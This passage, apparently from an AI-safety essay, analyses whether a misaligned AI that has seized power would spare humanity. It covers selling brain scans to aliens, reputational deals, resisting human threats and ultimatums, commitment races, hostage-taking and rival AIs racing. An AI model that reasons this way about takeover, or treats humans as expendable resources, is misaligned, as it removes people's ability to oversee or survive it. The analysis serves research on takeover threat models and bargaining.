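| Loss from a month's delay to keep Earth livable | 6,000 stars | 190,000 stars |
| Lowest price that justifies scanning, if the chance of a sale is 1% | 40,000 stars | 1.2 million stars |
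| That price as a share of an equally large buyer's territory | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The AI should make the scans if the price multiplied by the chance of a sale is greater than what it loses through the delay. A price of 40,000 stars would be a tiny share of the ten trillion the buyer would own. The same share of humanity's present income is about $400,000 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting endangered animals.

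Only a very patient AI would wait for the sale. If it discounted the future by one ten-millionth per year, a payment due in 200 million years would be worth about two billionths of its face value.

The AI would also be in a weak bargaining position when the buyer arrived. It would already have made the scans and would have no other use for them, so it would gain by selling at any price. Under Nash's rule, with linear returns on both sides, it would get half of what the scans were worth to the buyer, so in the first column the buyer would have to value them at 80,000 stars or more. The AI could copy the scans and sell them to several civilisations, but a buyer who only wanted humans to exist somewhere might wait for another to pay.

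Forgery could prevent such a sale. A superintelligence that had studied human history could probably invent billions of plausible people without scanning anyone. If buyers couldn't tell real scans from invented ones, they would pay little for either, and the AI would have no reason to make real ones. Buyers might be able to check by inspecting the AI's records or its mind, so forgery is a less serious problem if they are at least as advanced as the AI.

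The AI might not scan everyone. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an essay addressed to a future AI, argues that the AI may later discover a use for humans even if it sees none now. A counter-essay, also called *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, accepts some of its reasons for keeping humans but points out that they justify keeping far fewer humans than are alive now. If buyers would pay almost as much for ten thousand people as for eight billion, the AI could scan ten thousand and hardly delay its expansion.

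### Why the AI would store scans instead of people

If keeping the Earth livable delayed the AI by a month, it would lose about 15 times as much as it would by taking two days to scan everyone. Living people might also build a rival AI, which stored scans can't do. The AI could send copies of the scans with every wave of its expansion, so they would already be at the frontier when a buyer appeared. A population on Earth might be hundreds of millions of light years away.

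A living population would also change over 200 million years. After about eight million generations, its members might have little in common with anyone alive today, so a buyer who wanted the original humans would do better with the scans.

Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* argues that the AI should avoid killing humans because it could always kill them later, but couldn't undo killing them. Brain scans weaken this argument because they let the AI take the Earth now and still have the scans to sell to aliens. Turchin seems to have foreseen this, because one of his later appeals has the heading "Kill us in reversible way".

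Buyers could make it worthwhile for the AI to keep humans alive if they paid enough more for living humans than for scans. In the first column of the table, the AI loses about 5,800 more stars by keeping the Earth livable than by scanning everyone. With a 1% chance of a sale, it would need to expect buyers to pay an extra 580,000 stars for a living civilisation, and more if it feared a rival. Buyers who cared about people's wishes might pay such a premium, but the AI would have to guess whether they would long before it met them.

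Whether the sale counts as survival depends on one's view of scanning. Soares would still say that the AI had killed everyone. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt's estimate of how many people an AI would kill excluded those whose brains it preserves and later revives. An AI in a hurry is unlikely to ask eight billion people for permission, so under his later definition, whether each person counts as killed would depend on whether they would object on reflection. Two people scanned in the same way might therefore be classified differently.

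Even someone happy to live on as an upload would have to accept a very long gap before waking, and would never wake if no buyer came.

### Whether anyone would want these particular humans

A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research raised the main objection to the sale, which is that some aliens would have to be not just kind but sad that humans in particular no longer exist, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Aliens who simply wanted more happiness in the universe could use the 40,000 stars to create far more happy beings than the eight billion humans they would otherwise revive. The reader still thought aliens were more likely to save humanity than humans in other branches of history were, because he expected those humans to be too rare to have much to offer.

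Greenblatt replies in his notes that it would be enough for a tiny fraction of powerful beings to spend a non-trivial part of their resources on buying humans or their brain scans, and he thinks it very likely that some of them care about such things. Even if alignment is very hard, there may be aliens who were more competent at it than humans, or AIs that care a little. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* had reached a similar answer after asking why aliens should be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo. The commenter reasoned that there is only one AI but there may be many aliens, so some might care even if the average one doesn't.

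The more civilisations the AI meets, the rarer buyers can be without making a sale less likely. If it has a dozen neighbours and each independently has a 1% chance of being a buyer, the chance of finding at least one is about 11%. With the same dozen neighbours, the 1% chance of a sale in the table requires only about one civilisation in 1,200 to be a buyer. But the neighbours' values may not be independent. If nearly every species loses control to a misaligned AI, most of the neighbours will be misaligned AIs, and meeting twelve of them may not help much more than meeting one.

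Human attitudes give some reason to think that alien buyers exist. Many people think saving an existing person matters more than creating a new one, and Greenblatt takes this as a hint that aliens might put considerable value on keeping human civilisation going. Soares suggests that humans who had built a friendly AI might rescue a species from the AI that had wiped it out. But this is evidence from only one species, and other minds may have evolved or been built without any such preference.

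Other buyers, such as scientists, might pay for the scans as a record of how a civilisation produces an AI, without ever running them. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence* worried that persuading an AI to keep humans for their possible usefulness might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of extreme suffering, since humans could be useful without having lives worth living. A paperclip maximiser would sell to the highest bidder, regardless of what the buyer planned to do with the humans or scans.

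### Reputation with stronger civilisations

The AI might also treat humans well because it expects to meet somebody stronger than itself. Miller and colleagues suggested that kindness to life on Earth could serve as a signal to such powers. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* develops this into a deal in which aliens, the owners of a simulation or later versions of the AI use its treatment of its makers to judge whether it can be trusted. Turchin asks the AI to devote a millionth of its resources to acting benevolently, which for an AI with a single galaxy is the energy of about 100,000 stars. He also mentions that aliens might already be watching from within the Solar System and would punish an AI for killing people, though he gives this less than a 1% chance.

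Reputation wouldn't have to matter much to outweigh a month's delay. Suppose good relations with its neighbours would be worth 1% of everything the AI owns, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that having those relations depends on how it treats humans. Sparing humans then brings the AI an expected gain of 10⁻⁸ of what it owns, while the delay loses it at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its territory.

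But a stronger power might equally disapprove of an AI that spared a species capable of building dangerous rivals. Turchin answers that the two possibilities don't cancel out, because an AI that has spared humans can still get rid of them once it learns that somebody wants this. This is a good reason for the AI to wait before doing anything irreversible, but a weaker reason to keep people alive if it could keep scans of them instead. A stronger power that regarded scanning as murder might still disapprove, however.

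Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the being or group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, which could include galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or this world may be a simulation. Its members might agree on norms, much as countries do. They could influence places they don't control by predicting how the inhabitants will act and responding in places the inhabitants care about. They might also meet the inhabitants later.

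Bostrom concludes that humans have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, meaning one that cooperates and respects the host's norms. He expects a superintelligence to see these reasons for itself, but it would act on the moral reasons only if it had moral motives. Some of the self-interested reasons may depend on uncertainty that it later resolves.

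His argument would protect humans only if the norms required an AI to look after its makers, and he doesn't claim that they do. For example, the host might give more weight to powerful civilisations than to weak ones, and a species that had just lost its planet might then count for very little. He also suggests that the host may care less about a new AI's particular goals than about whether it cooperates and is easily satisfied. If misaligned AIs tend to end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might even prefer humans to fail at alignment, because that would produce another ally. If misaligned AIs have many competing goals, the host has more reason to want humans to succeed.

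*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea rests on assumptions that need better support: that advanced AIs will have certain motives, that aliens will be rational and want to expand, and that very different minds will come to think alike. The reputation argument also assumes that a stronger power could learn something useful from an AI's kindness to humans. If sparing humans takes so few resources, an untrustworthy AI that expected to be observed would spare them too. Killing them might still count against an AI, by showing that it was reckless or hadn't thought ahead. But a neighbour worried about a paperclip maximiser would mainly fear that it wanted everyone's territory, and a good record with humans wouldn't change that. A neighbour advanced enough to read the AI's mind could find out directly whether the AI would keep an agreement, and would have little need to know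 how it had treated anyone else.

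## Threats, ultimatums and how large a share could be claimed

The aliens, simulators and distant humans in these proposals mostly offer the AI something it wants, but they could also try to frighten it. Hurting somebody often takes far fewer resources than giving them something they value. People with too little to trade for half the universe might therefore hope to get it by warning the AI that they will punish it for keeping the whole. Whether this could work depends on what counts as a threat and on who else might be making threats.

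### Telling a threat from an offer

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ignores Bob | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

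The usual test compares these results with a baseline, the $10,000 Bob would have had if Alice hadn't existed or had ignored him. He ends up with less than that whether he pays or refuses, so Alice is threatening him. If she instead proposed to mend his roof for $1,000, he could refuse and still have his $10,000, so that would be an offer.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* adds that a threat is a true threat only if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than not carrying it out. Alice's threat meets this condition because pressing the button would lose her $500 and gain her nothing. A bank's warning that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage doesn't meet it, because repossession recovers the bank's money and the bank would do it even if warnings had no effect. The legal scholar Elhauge similarly distinguishes contrived from uncontrived threats,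 and regards contrived blackmail threats as always coercive.

People often disagree about the baseline. If a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond, the child is no worse off than if nobody had come by. Many people would still call this extortion, because they think the passer-by should save the child anyway. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* notes that even in a street robbery, the baseline might be what the victim expected to keep, wanted to keep or had a right to keep. Ginsburg and Shechtman, in *Blackmail*, complained that legal writers had no definition separating blackmail from lawful bargaining, such as a key employee's threat to quit unless he gets a raise.

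In 2022 Soares discussed a plan to punish simulated copies of an AI that cares only about keeping its own reward signal at 1. Humans who kept control in a few worlds would run many copies of the AI and set the reward to 0 for any copy that refused to hand over half the universe. Suppose they run 1,000 copies for each real AI. If the AI refuses, its average reward is about 0.001. If it hands over half, Soares puts the average at 0.5. The plan is a threat because the AI's average reward would have been 1 without the simulations.

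Matolcsi's proposal of ten planets is also an offer by the same test, because a paperclip maximiser that turns them down has as many paperclips as if nobody had simulated it. Matolcsi would even let it retire to a server. He also thinks it is wrong to make things as bad as possible by another agent's standards, whether or not doing so would work.

Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants only to survive are harder to classify. A simulated AI that harms people unnecessarily has at most a 25% chance of surviving, but without the simulators it would never have existed. The simulators do make the AI worse off if it judges by its overall chance of survival. For an AI that is 91% likely to be in a simulation, this chance is 32% if it harms humans and 99.9% if it hands over power. Without the simulators it would be 100%. Matolcsi replies that an AI with most kinds of goals would probably be glad that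 the simulated versions existed. That seems right for an AI that wants as many surviving copies as possible, but not for one that wants each copy to be as safe as possible.

### Why an LDT agent might refuse

Once Alice has made her threat and Bob is sure she means it, he can pay and keep $9,000 or refuse and have nothing, so a CDT agent pays. An LDT agent also considers how its policy affects Alice's decision to threaten it. If she can predict that Bob will refuse, she expects a threat to gain her nothing and perhaps lose her $500, so she doesn't make one and Bob keeps his $10,000. Supporters of LDT therefore expect LDT agents to refuse threats.

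Soares thinks an AI can defeat anyone who threatens it because they think the threat might work. Such a person would give up the plan if they knew the AI would refuse, so the AI can stop them by being an agent that refuses. To influence it, they would have to be willing to punish it even when they knew this would achieve nothing. They would also have to be able to tell whether the AI was the kind that gives in.

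Some threateners might punish out of stubbornness, not calculation. If they would punish the AI whether or not it gave in, it gains nothing by giving in. But if they punish only those who refuse, refusing won't discourage them.

Suppose Bob could face many people with buttons like Alice's, and has a fresh $10,000 each time. Let *u* be the number who will threaten him regardless of his policy, and *o* the number of opportunists, who will threaten him only if they expect him to pay. He loses $1,000 × (*u* + *o*) if he always pays and $10,000 × *u* if he always refuses. Refusing is better only if *o* is more than nine times *u*, which means opportunists must make up over 90% of the possible threateners.

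Soares guesses that opportunists are common enough for an AI to refuse even a sincere fanatic. If AIs gave in to fanatics, opportunists would have a reason to turn themselves into fanatics and hide that they had done so deliberately. He accepts that an LDT agent might give in if nobody it could ever meet would be tempted to do this. So the claim that LDT agents refuse threats is an unproven conjecture about which agents exist and how much they own.

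A driver who follows logical decision theory (LDT) swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because nobody rolled it in the expectation that he would. This gives other agents a reason to make themselves look as unresponsive as boulders. A company does something similar when it sends an angry customer to an employee who has no authority to give refunds. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* pointed out that the target and the threatener each want to settle their own policy without regard to the other's, so that the other has to adapt.

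### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10. The other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1. A responder who always refuses less than $5 can't be exploited this way, but gets nothing when a proposer offers less because they sincerely disagree about what is fair.

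Yudkowsky suggested a strategy between these two. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts a lower offer of *d* dollars with a probability just under 5 ÷ (10 − *d*). The proposer keeps 10 − *d* dollars if the responder accepts, so a low offer earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average, and offering half would have been better.

| Offer | Proposer keeps if accepted | Chance of accepting (just under) | Responder's average |
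|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | Always accepts | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 | $0.56 |

The strategy can also handle threats. Compared with the fair result, let *G* be what the other side gains if its demand succeeds and *L* what it loses if the demand fails. Giving in with a probability just under *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*) makes the demand unprofitable. For example, if Alice gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, he can pay her just under a third of the time without giving her a reason to threaten him.

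This protects only someone whose refusal causes the other side a loss. After a takeover, the AI can take everything whether or not humans agree, so *L* is zero and the AI loses nothing by making a stingy offer, even if humans are certain to refuse it. If the proposer in the $10 game could keep $9.99 after a refusal, they would never offer more than a cent, however stubborn the responder was.

Humans might arrange to do more damage by refusing a deal, for example with a "dead hand" device that destroys resources after a takeover. But the AI would have had those resources if humans had never existed, so by the baseline test this is a threat. An AI that refuses to give in to threats might not make concessions, even if it had failed to disable the device.

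Humans in worlds where they kept control are in a stronger position, because the AI loses their payment if they refuse to trade. Suppose they would pay up to 10⁻⁷ of a universe to save an Earth in a world of equal weight, and the AI gives up only 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ by sparing it. Splitting the gain evenly would mean a payment of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the AI demanded 9 × 10⁻⁸, they could accept with a probability just under 5/9, so that the AI would gain nothing by asking for more than the even split. But if they refused, the people they were trying to save would die.

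### Commitment races

The ultimatum strategy assumes that the other side will take the responder's policy into account. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers what happens if each side tries to fix its own policy first. The agents he calls consequentialists choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options out of malice. They will bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation.

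Kokotajlo's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw away their steering wheel wins, if the other driver sees it. If both throw away their wheels at once, they crash. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, even if it didn't act earlier in time. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other side, when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't make herself carry this out, but an AI could rewrite its own code to make a threat binding.

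Even AIs that only want to defend themselves could end up at war. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the best result it could hope for. Suppose the AI that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution values a share *h* at √*h*, and the other values its share in proportion to its size. Nash's solution would give the first AI a third of the total, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give it about 38%. If the first AI insists on 38% and the other on two thirds, their demands add up to about 105%, and they fight over the extra 5%.

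Yudkowsky thinks that races to commit first occur only between agents that react foolishly to an apparently committed opponent. If someone demanded $6 out of $10, he would agree with slightly less than 5/6 probability, no matter how early they had committed to the demand. Kokotajlo doubts that AIs will be this sensible when it matters, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to commit before they become wise.

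DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, raises the more basic objection that the fair policy avoids conflict only if nearly every powerful agent adopts it, or if the others choose their best response to it. An agent that follows the policy refuses to adapt to its opponents' demands for fear of exploitation, and they may refuse to adapt to its demands for the same reason. Making both sides updateless doesn't help, because each then ignores what it learns about the other's demand, and they still play Chicken as if neither could see the other's choice. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because fair demands are acceptable to more opponents than aggressive ones.

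*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an AI could escape the problem by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands, like the 5% above, from leading to disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is looking for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) studies arrangements that would leave all parties better off if they all adopted them, and how AIs might accidentally rule these out by committing too soon. DiGiovanni describes why a misaligned AI might refuse such an arrangement if it expects an aligned AI to back down from a fight. With the arrangement in place, the aligned AI would have less to lose if negotiations failed, so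 it may demand more.

### Humans as hostages

Caring about humans makes an AI vulnerable to threats that wouldn't work on a paperclip maximiser. A rival with human brain scans could run them and threaten to torture the resulting people unless the caring AI handed over some territory. If Greenblatt is right that keeping humanity as uploads takes about 10⁻¹² of the reachable universe, carrying out this threat would take few resources. A rival that demanded a thousandth of the universe would expect a net gain if the threat had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of working.

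A rival AI that took humans hostage could put more pressure on an AI that cared about them by treating them worse. The hostages might therefore end up far worse off than if an indifferent AI had killed them. Refusing to give in would protect them if the rival foresaw the refusal and never made the threat. But if the two AIs had already locked in incompatible commitments, the rival might carry out its threat. Kokotajlo worries that even an AI with good values could get into such fights with other value systems, and writes that "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead" if it did.

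Paying AIs to spare humans could create a similar danger. An AI that wants the Earth's resources and accepts payment to leave them alone is trading. But an AI that would have left the Earth alone anyway might threaten to burn it to collect the payment, or might create new humans and demand payment for sparing them too. Distant payers could reduce this danger by paying an AI only for resources it would otherwise have used, and by offering little more than those resources were worth to it. But keeping payments low conflicts with the case for generous ones, which are more likely to persuade an AI that doubts whether anyone will pay.

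### Why ask for a planet

In most cases, humans who keep control would not own enough to trade for half the universe in the worlds where AIs take over. If humans keep control in a proportion *p* of worlds, they own *p* universes and would need to compensate AIs for (1 − *p*) ÷ 2. Even giving away everything would be enough only if *p* was above a third. If humans win in 1% of worlds, they own 0.01 of a universe and would need 0.495. Compensating the same AIs for a month's delay would take less than two billionths of what those humans own.

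The AI has a strong reason to resist a threat that demands half the universe, so threats don't offer an easy way around this budget. If it gave half of what it had left to everyone who threatened it, it would have less than a thousandth of the universe after ten threats. In the example with the reward signal, refusing loses the AI its whole reward and giving in loses it half, so a policy of refusing is better once opportunists outnumber the threateners who can't be deterred. If the demand were for only a billionth of the universe, opportunists would have to outnumber them by about a billion to one. A threat that demands a planet is therefore more likely to work than one that demands half of everything, though anyone who wanted only a planet could trade for it instead.

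Matolcsi asks for more than a planet only if the AI has a bounded goal. He asks a paperclip maximiser only to leave people alive on Earth. Doing so would take so little from the AI that the two sides could disagree enormously about fair terms and still both gain from a deal.

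## When several AIs share power

An AI with no rivals would lose only about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe by delaying a month, because most of the resources it hasn't reached yet stay where they are. A rival expanding at the same time would take them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano pointed out that going a few days faster hardly increases what a whole society of AIs ends up with, but can greatly increase one member's share. He thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover.

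### How a rival raises the price

Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that grow at the same rate, and they later divide the universe in proportion to the size of their industries. One of them starts a month late to keep the Earth livable. The share it loses depends on how fast industry grows.

| Time for industry to double | Final share of the AI that waits a month | Fraction of the universe it loses by waiting |
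|---|---|---|
| A year | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Three and a half months | 45% | 5% |
| A month | 33% | 17% |
| A week | 5% | 45% |

Even in the slowest of these races, the AI loses almost a billion times as much from the month as a single ruler would. The loss could also be total, since the larger AI might defeat the smaller one.

Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. Another commenter gave at most an 80% chance that several groups of AIs would compete. Competition depends on how many different goals the AIs have, since even a million copies of one AI have no reason to race each other if they all share the same goal.

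### A dilemma for two AIs

In the race where industry doubles every three and a half months, the AI that waits loses a tenth of its share. Suppose both AIs care slightly about humans, each valuing the Earth's survival as much as a thousandth of the universe. The Earth survives only if both wait, because either one's industry alone could overheat it. Their payoffs are given below as fractions of the universe, leaving out the loss of about 10⁻¹¹ if both wait.

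| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.501 each | A 0.45, B 0.55 |
| A races | A 0.55, B 0.45 | 0.5 each |

Each AI gets about 0.05 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and the Earth is lost, though both would have preferred a binding agreement to spare it. Without an agreement, even an AI that was sure the other would hold back would race unless it valued the Earth at more than a twentieth of the universe. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motive to keep humans alive, but a motive of a thousandth would be 50 times too small to stop an AI from racing here.

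Keeping people only as uploads wouldn't solve the problem. An AI that took two days to scan everyone's brain would lose about 0.3% of the universe to its rival, three times the share it would be willing to give up to save the Earth.

A binding agreement reduces the loss from waiting to almost nothing. If both AIs wait a month, neither gains on the other, and together they lose only the 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the universe that a single ruler would lose. Only one of them then needs to care about humans. If B is indifferent to them, it loses about 8.5 × 10⁻¹² of the universe by waiting, and A would be willing to compensate it with any amount up to a thousandth. But if neither AI cares about humans and no outside party compensates them for waiting, an agreement doesn't help humans, because the two AIs would use it to divide the universe peacefully and dismantle the Earth together.

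### What the agreement needs

Two AIs could agree to limit industry on Earth and keep competing elsewhere, as long as the limit slowed both equally. Each must be able to check that the other is keeping to the limit. This may be easier than verifying most arms treaties, because the main danger to people on Earth is the heat that industry gives off, and a large factory can't easily hide its heat from a rival with satellites.

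The agreement also has to leave each AI with nothing to gain by cheating. An AI that secretly starts early gains a head start until its rival notices and starts racing too, but it then loses the Earth, which it values at a thousandth of the universe. If industry doubles every three and a half months, a head start of about 14 hours is worth as much to the AI as the Earth. Two AIs that could detect and match a breach faster than this would need no court or police to enforce the agreement. If industry doubled every week, they would have about an hour to detect and match it.

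AIs that can read each other's code might make binding promises directly, as FairBot does in the prisoner's dilemma. They would still have to finish negotiating before any of them did much harm to the Earth, and pressure to commit first could spoil the talks.

More parties make the agreement harder to reach. Greenblatt points out that if only some of the AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others reach a deal with them or fight them. If a hundred AIs could each wreck the Earth, and each independently had a 99% chance of joining an agreement and keeping it, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 37%. A coalition strong enough to punish the rest could protect the Earth without unanimous consent, but its members would need a reason to spend resources on it.

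### One buyer among many

Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one cares about humans. If twenty AIs each had an independent 5% chance of caring slightly, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. If an AI that cared owned 1% of the universe and the others were indifferent, it could compensate all of them for a month's delay with about two billionths of its property. If it owned only a millionth of the universe, it would need to spend less than 0.002% of its property.

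Sharing power also makes it easier for outsiders to bargain for human survival. Greenblatt notes that others who want humans alive could trade either with the AI that threatens humans or with one of that AI's trading partners. For example, humans in another branch of history can't influence a CDT agent that cares only about its own world. But if one AI in the coalition accepts their offer, it can give the other AIs ordinary matter and energy in exchange for sparing humans, even if those AIs don't accept acausal trade.

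An AI that wants to bargain with other AIs to preserve the Earth needs resources to offer them. If it alone slows down to protect humans, it may lose its share of resources, or a war, before talks begin, but racing to keep its resources may help destroy the Earth before it can make a deal.

An AI that cares about humans may also find that the other AIs demand far more than they would lose by agreeing. Suppose it would give them at most a hundred-thousandth of the universe, while a month's delay would make them lose a total of 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of it. If each of them can wreck the Earth alone, each can demand most of the difference, and the demands may add up to more than the first AI would give. If several AIs care about humans, each may also wait for another to give up its resources.

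Some AIs might oppose sparing humans. Christiano mentions that an AI might dislike humans, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. An indifferent AI loses almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, but an AI with a special use for the planet could outbid one that wants to spare humans. Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one wants to spare humans, and also that at least one opposes it. The AIs' preferences may also be correlated, since AIs trained in similar ways on similar data could all care about humans or all be indifferent.

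### A bargain without humans

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that several AIs could divide the universe and the gains from dismantling the biosphere among themselves, and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Unless the AIs' goals are exactly opposed, they can trade with each other, so having several of them doesn't protect anyone else. Another commenter compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered the people whose land they wanted.

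Someone replied that AIs could also trade with humans, especially if the AIs had humanlike values or if people had AI tools, enhanced intelligence or emulated minds. The same person saw no clear reason why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with humans, since coordination is hard for everyone.

The reply is reasonable while humans control things that AIs need. Rival AIs might then compete for human support, as European powers often competed for local allies. But once humans have nothing to contribute, the AIs lose nothing by excluding them, even if the AIs find it hard to agree with each other.

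### Hanson's case for law

Some people expect law to protect humans even if humans have little to contribute. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about what future robots want and more about whether they obey a law that both sides accept. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell and don't much mind what their neighbours value, but they want low prices, familiar company and safety from theft. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their property in a vast and rich society, though not at the centre of it.

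*Seek Peace, Not Values* acknowledges that most horses could no longer earn their keep. Humans would therefore have to live on what they owned, though a very small holding could be enough. If they kept a billionth of all wealth, they could pay every AI for a month's delay almost 60 times over. But they would need to own things that grew with the AIs' economy. If that economy doubled every three and a half months, it would double 40 times in less than twelve years, and savings that stayed the same size would shrink to about a trillionth of their original share of wealth.

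The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates what Hanson hopes for by imagining a sect of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to make paperclips with their own money. They fill their garages and warehouses with paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, this is nobody else's business, and their neighbours have no reason to fear them. Carlsmith stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will be like this.

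A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* asked why people who could build robots that valued obeying the law wouldn't give them other good values too. Hanson would have to answer that robots could obey the law out of self-interest, whatever they valued. Another commenter thought the law would work only if it also stopped power from becoming concentrated, and asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that trading with an AI would in principle be far worse than having it want to please you.

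### Why AIs might uphold the law

Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests a self-interested reason for AIs not to rob humans. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone a stronger party tries to dominate. It lasts as long as the members who hold most of the group's power keep the promise. Anyone who wants the majority to rob a minority has to recruit secretly, because the people they approach may report them. The more people join, the more likely somebody is to notice. The risk of being caught doesn't depend on human kindness, so it might deter AIs too.

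Grace's other reason is that robbery sets a precedent. AIs that had just robbed one minority would expect it to be easier to rob another, and each would have to consider whether it might be next. Let *h* be the share of all wealth that humans own, and *q* the amount by which robbing them raises an AI's own chance of later losing everything. If the AIs divide the loot in proportion to what they already have, each one's wealth is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *h*), but it now keeps that wealth with a probability lower by *q*. An AI that was previously safe therefore expects to own

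(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *h*)

times as much as before, so joining the robbery is a bad decision whenever *q* is greater than *h*. If humans own a billionth of everything, a precedent that raises the danger by two in a billion is enough to protect them. If they own a tenth, it would have to raise the danger by more than 10 percentage points. The argument therefore protects a small human holding much better than a large one.

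AIs might take the precedent seriously because they will become obsolete too. An AI that newer ones will soon overtake has some reason to support a law that protects the weak.

*The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that people respect property more because it helps them coordinate than because of innate human values. As evidence that these values aren't innate, it cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers, who more or less require a successful hunter to give up his catch. It also describes Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation, and concluded that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others. The example also shows how this mechanism fails,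 because many people who would have been safer opposing the first injustice didn't realize it in time to help the victims.

### Where the law might stop

Grace worries most about an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs. If everyone can see that the law might stop there, robbing humans needn't make any AI feel less safe, and *q* falls to almost nothing. The conspirators would also need to do less secret recruiting, because each AI could guess which side the others would take. She therefore thinks humans would be safer in a society with many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, where it was unclear who would side with whom, and that having separate laws for humans and AIs from the beginning would be a terrible mistake.

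This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs contract and property rights, because the restrictions that come with those rights would together mark the boundary that Grace wants to blur. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their activities private. They would also give AIs special duties, such as reporting how they use computing power and staying out of weapons and political influence. An AI with property could be fined for breaking these rules, whereas one that already expects its owners to switch it off has little to lose. Each restriction has a good safety reason. For instance, an AI that could copy itself without limit might assemble a population that coordinated against humans.

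Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for them. Giving up that advantage would be a credible signal that humans meant to cooperate. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) likewise proposes letting AIs pursue their own goals openly within the law, so that they have less reason to deceive people or escape. However, an AI could use its rights to grow from moderately powerful to overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is a danger, which is why they want the duties. They think that if the first AI humans consider giving rights to is already overwhelmingly powerful, people die whether or not it gets them.

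*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that AIs could have property and law among themselves and leave humans out. Human law protects animals only where people happen to care about them. Nobody respected the property rights of dodos, and people have often ignored those of other human cultures. The dodo is a weak comparison, since dodos never belonged to a legal system that their killers relied on. Conquered peoples are a better comparison, because many had property and signed treaties, and their conquerors kept strict property laws among themselves.

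As Carlsmith describes it, Yudkowsky's view is that agents respect boundaries only because of force or ethics, and misaligned AIs will have all the force and none of the ethics. Grace would answer that force can still protect the weak if it is divided among many AIs that fear each other. That seems right, but it protects humans only as long as robbing humans would frighten those AIs or expose them to punishment.

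A takeover makes this much less likely. If AIs become rich by trading honestly and continue to respect human property, then by Greenblatt's definition they haven't taken over. AIs that have seized power have together already broken the most important laws protecting humans. They might still settle on a new rule that leaves people the Earth, but not for fear of setting a precedent, since they have already set it.

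### Deaths while the AIs are taking power

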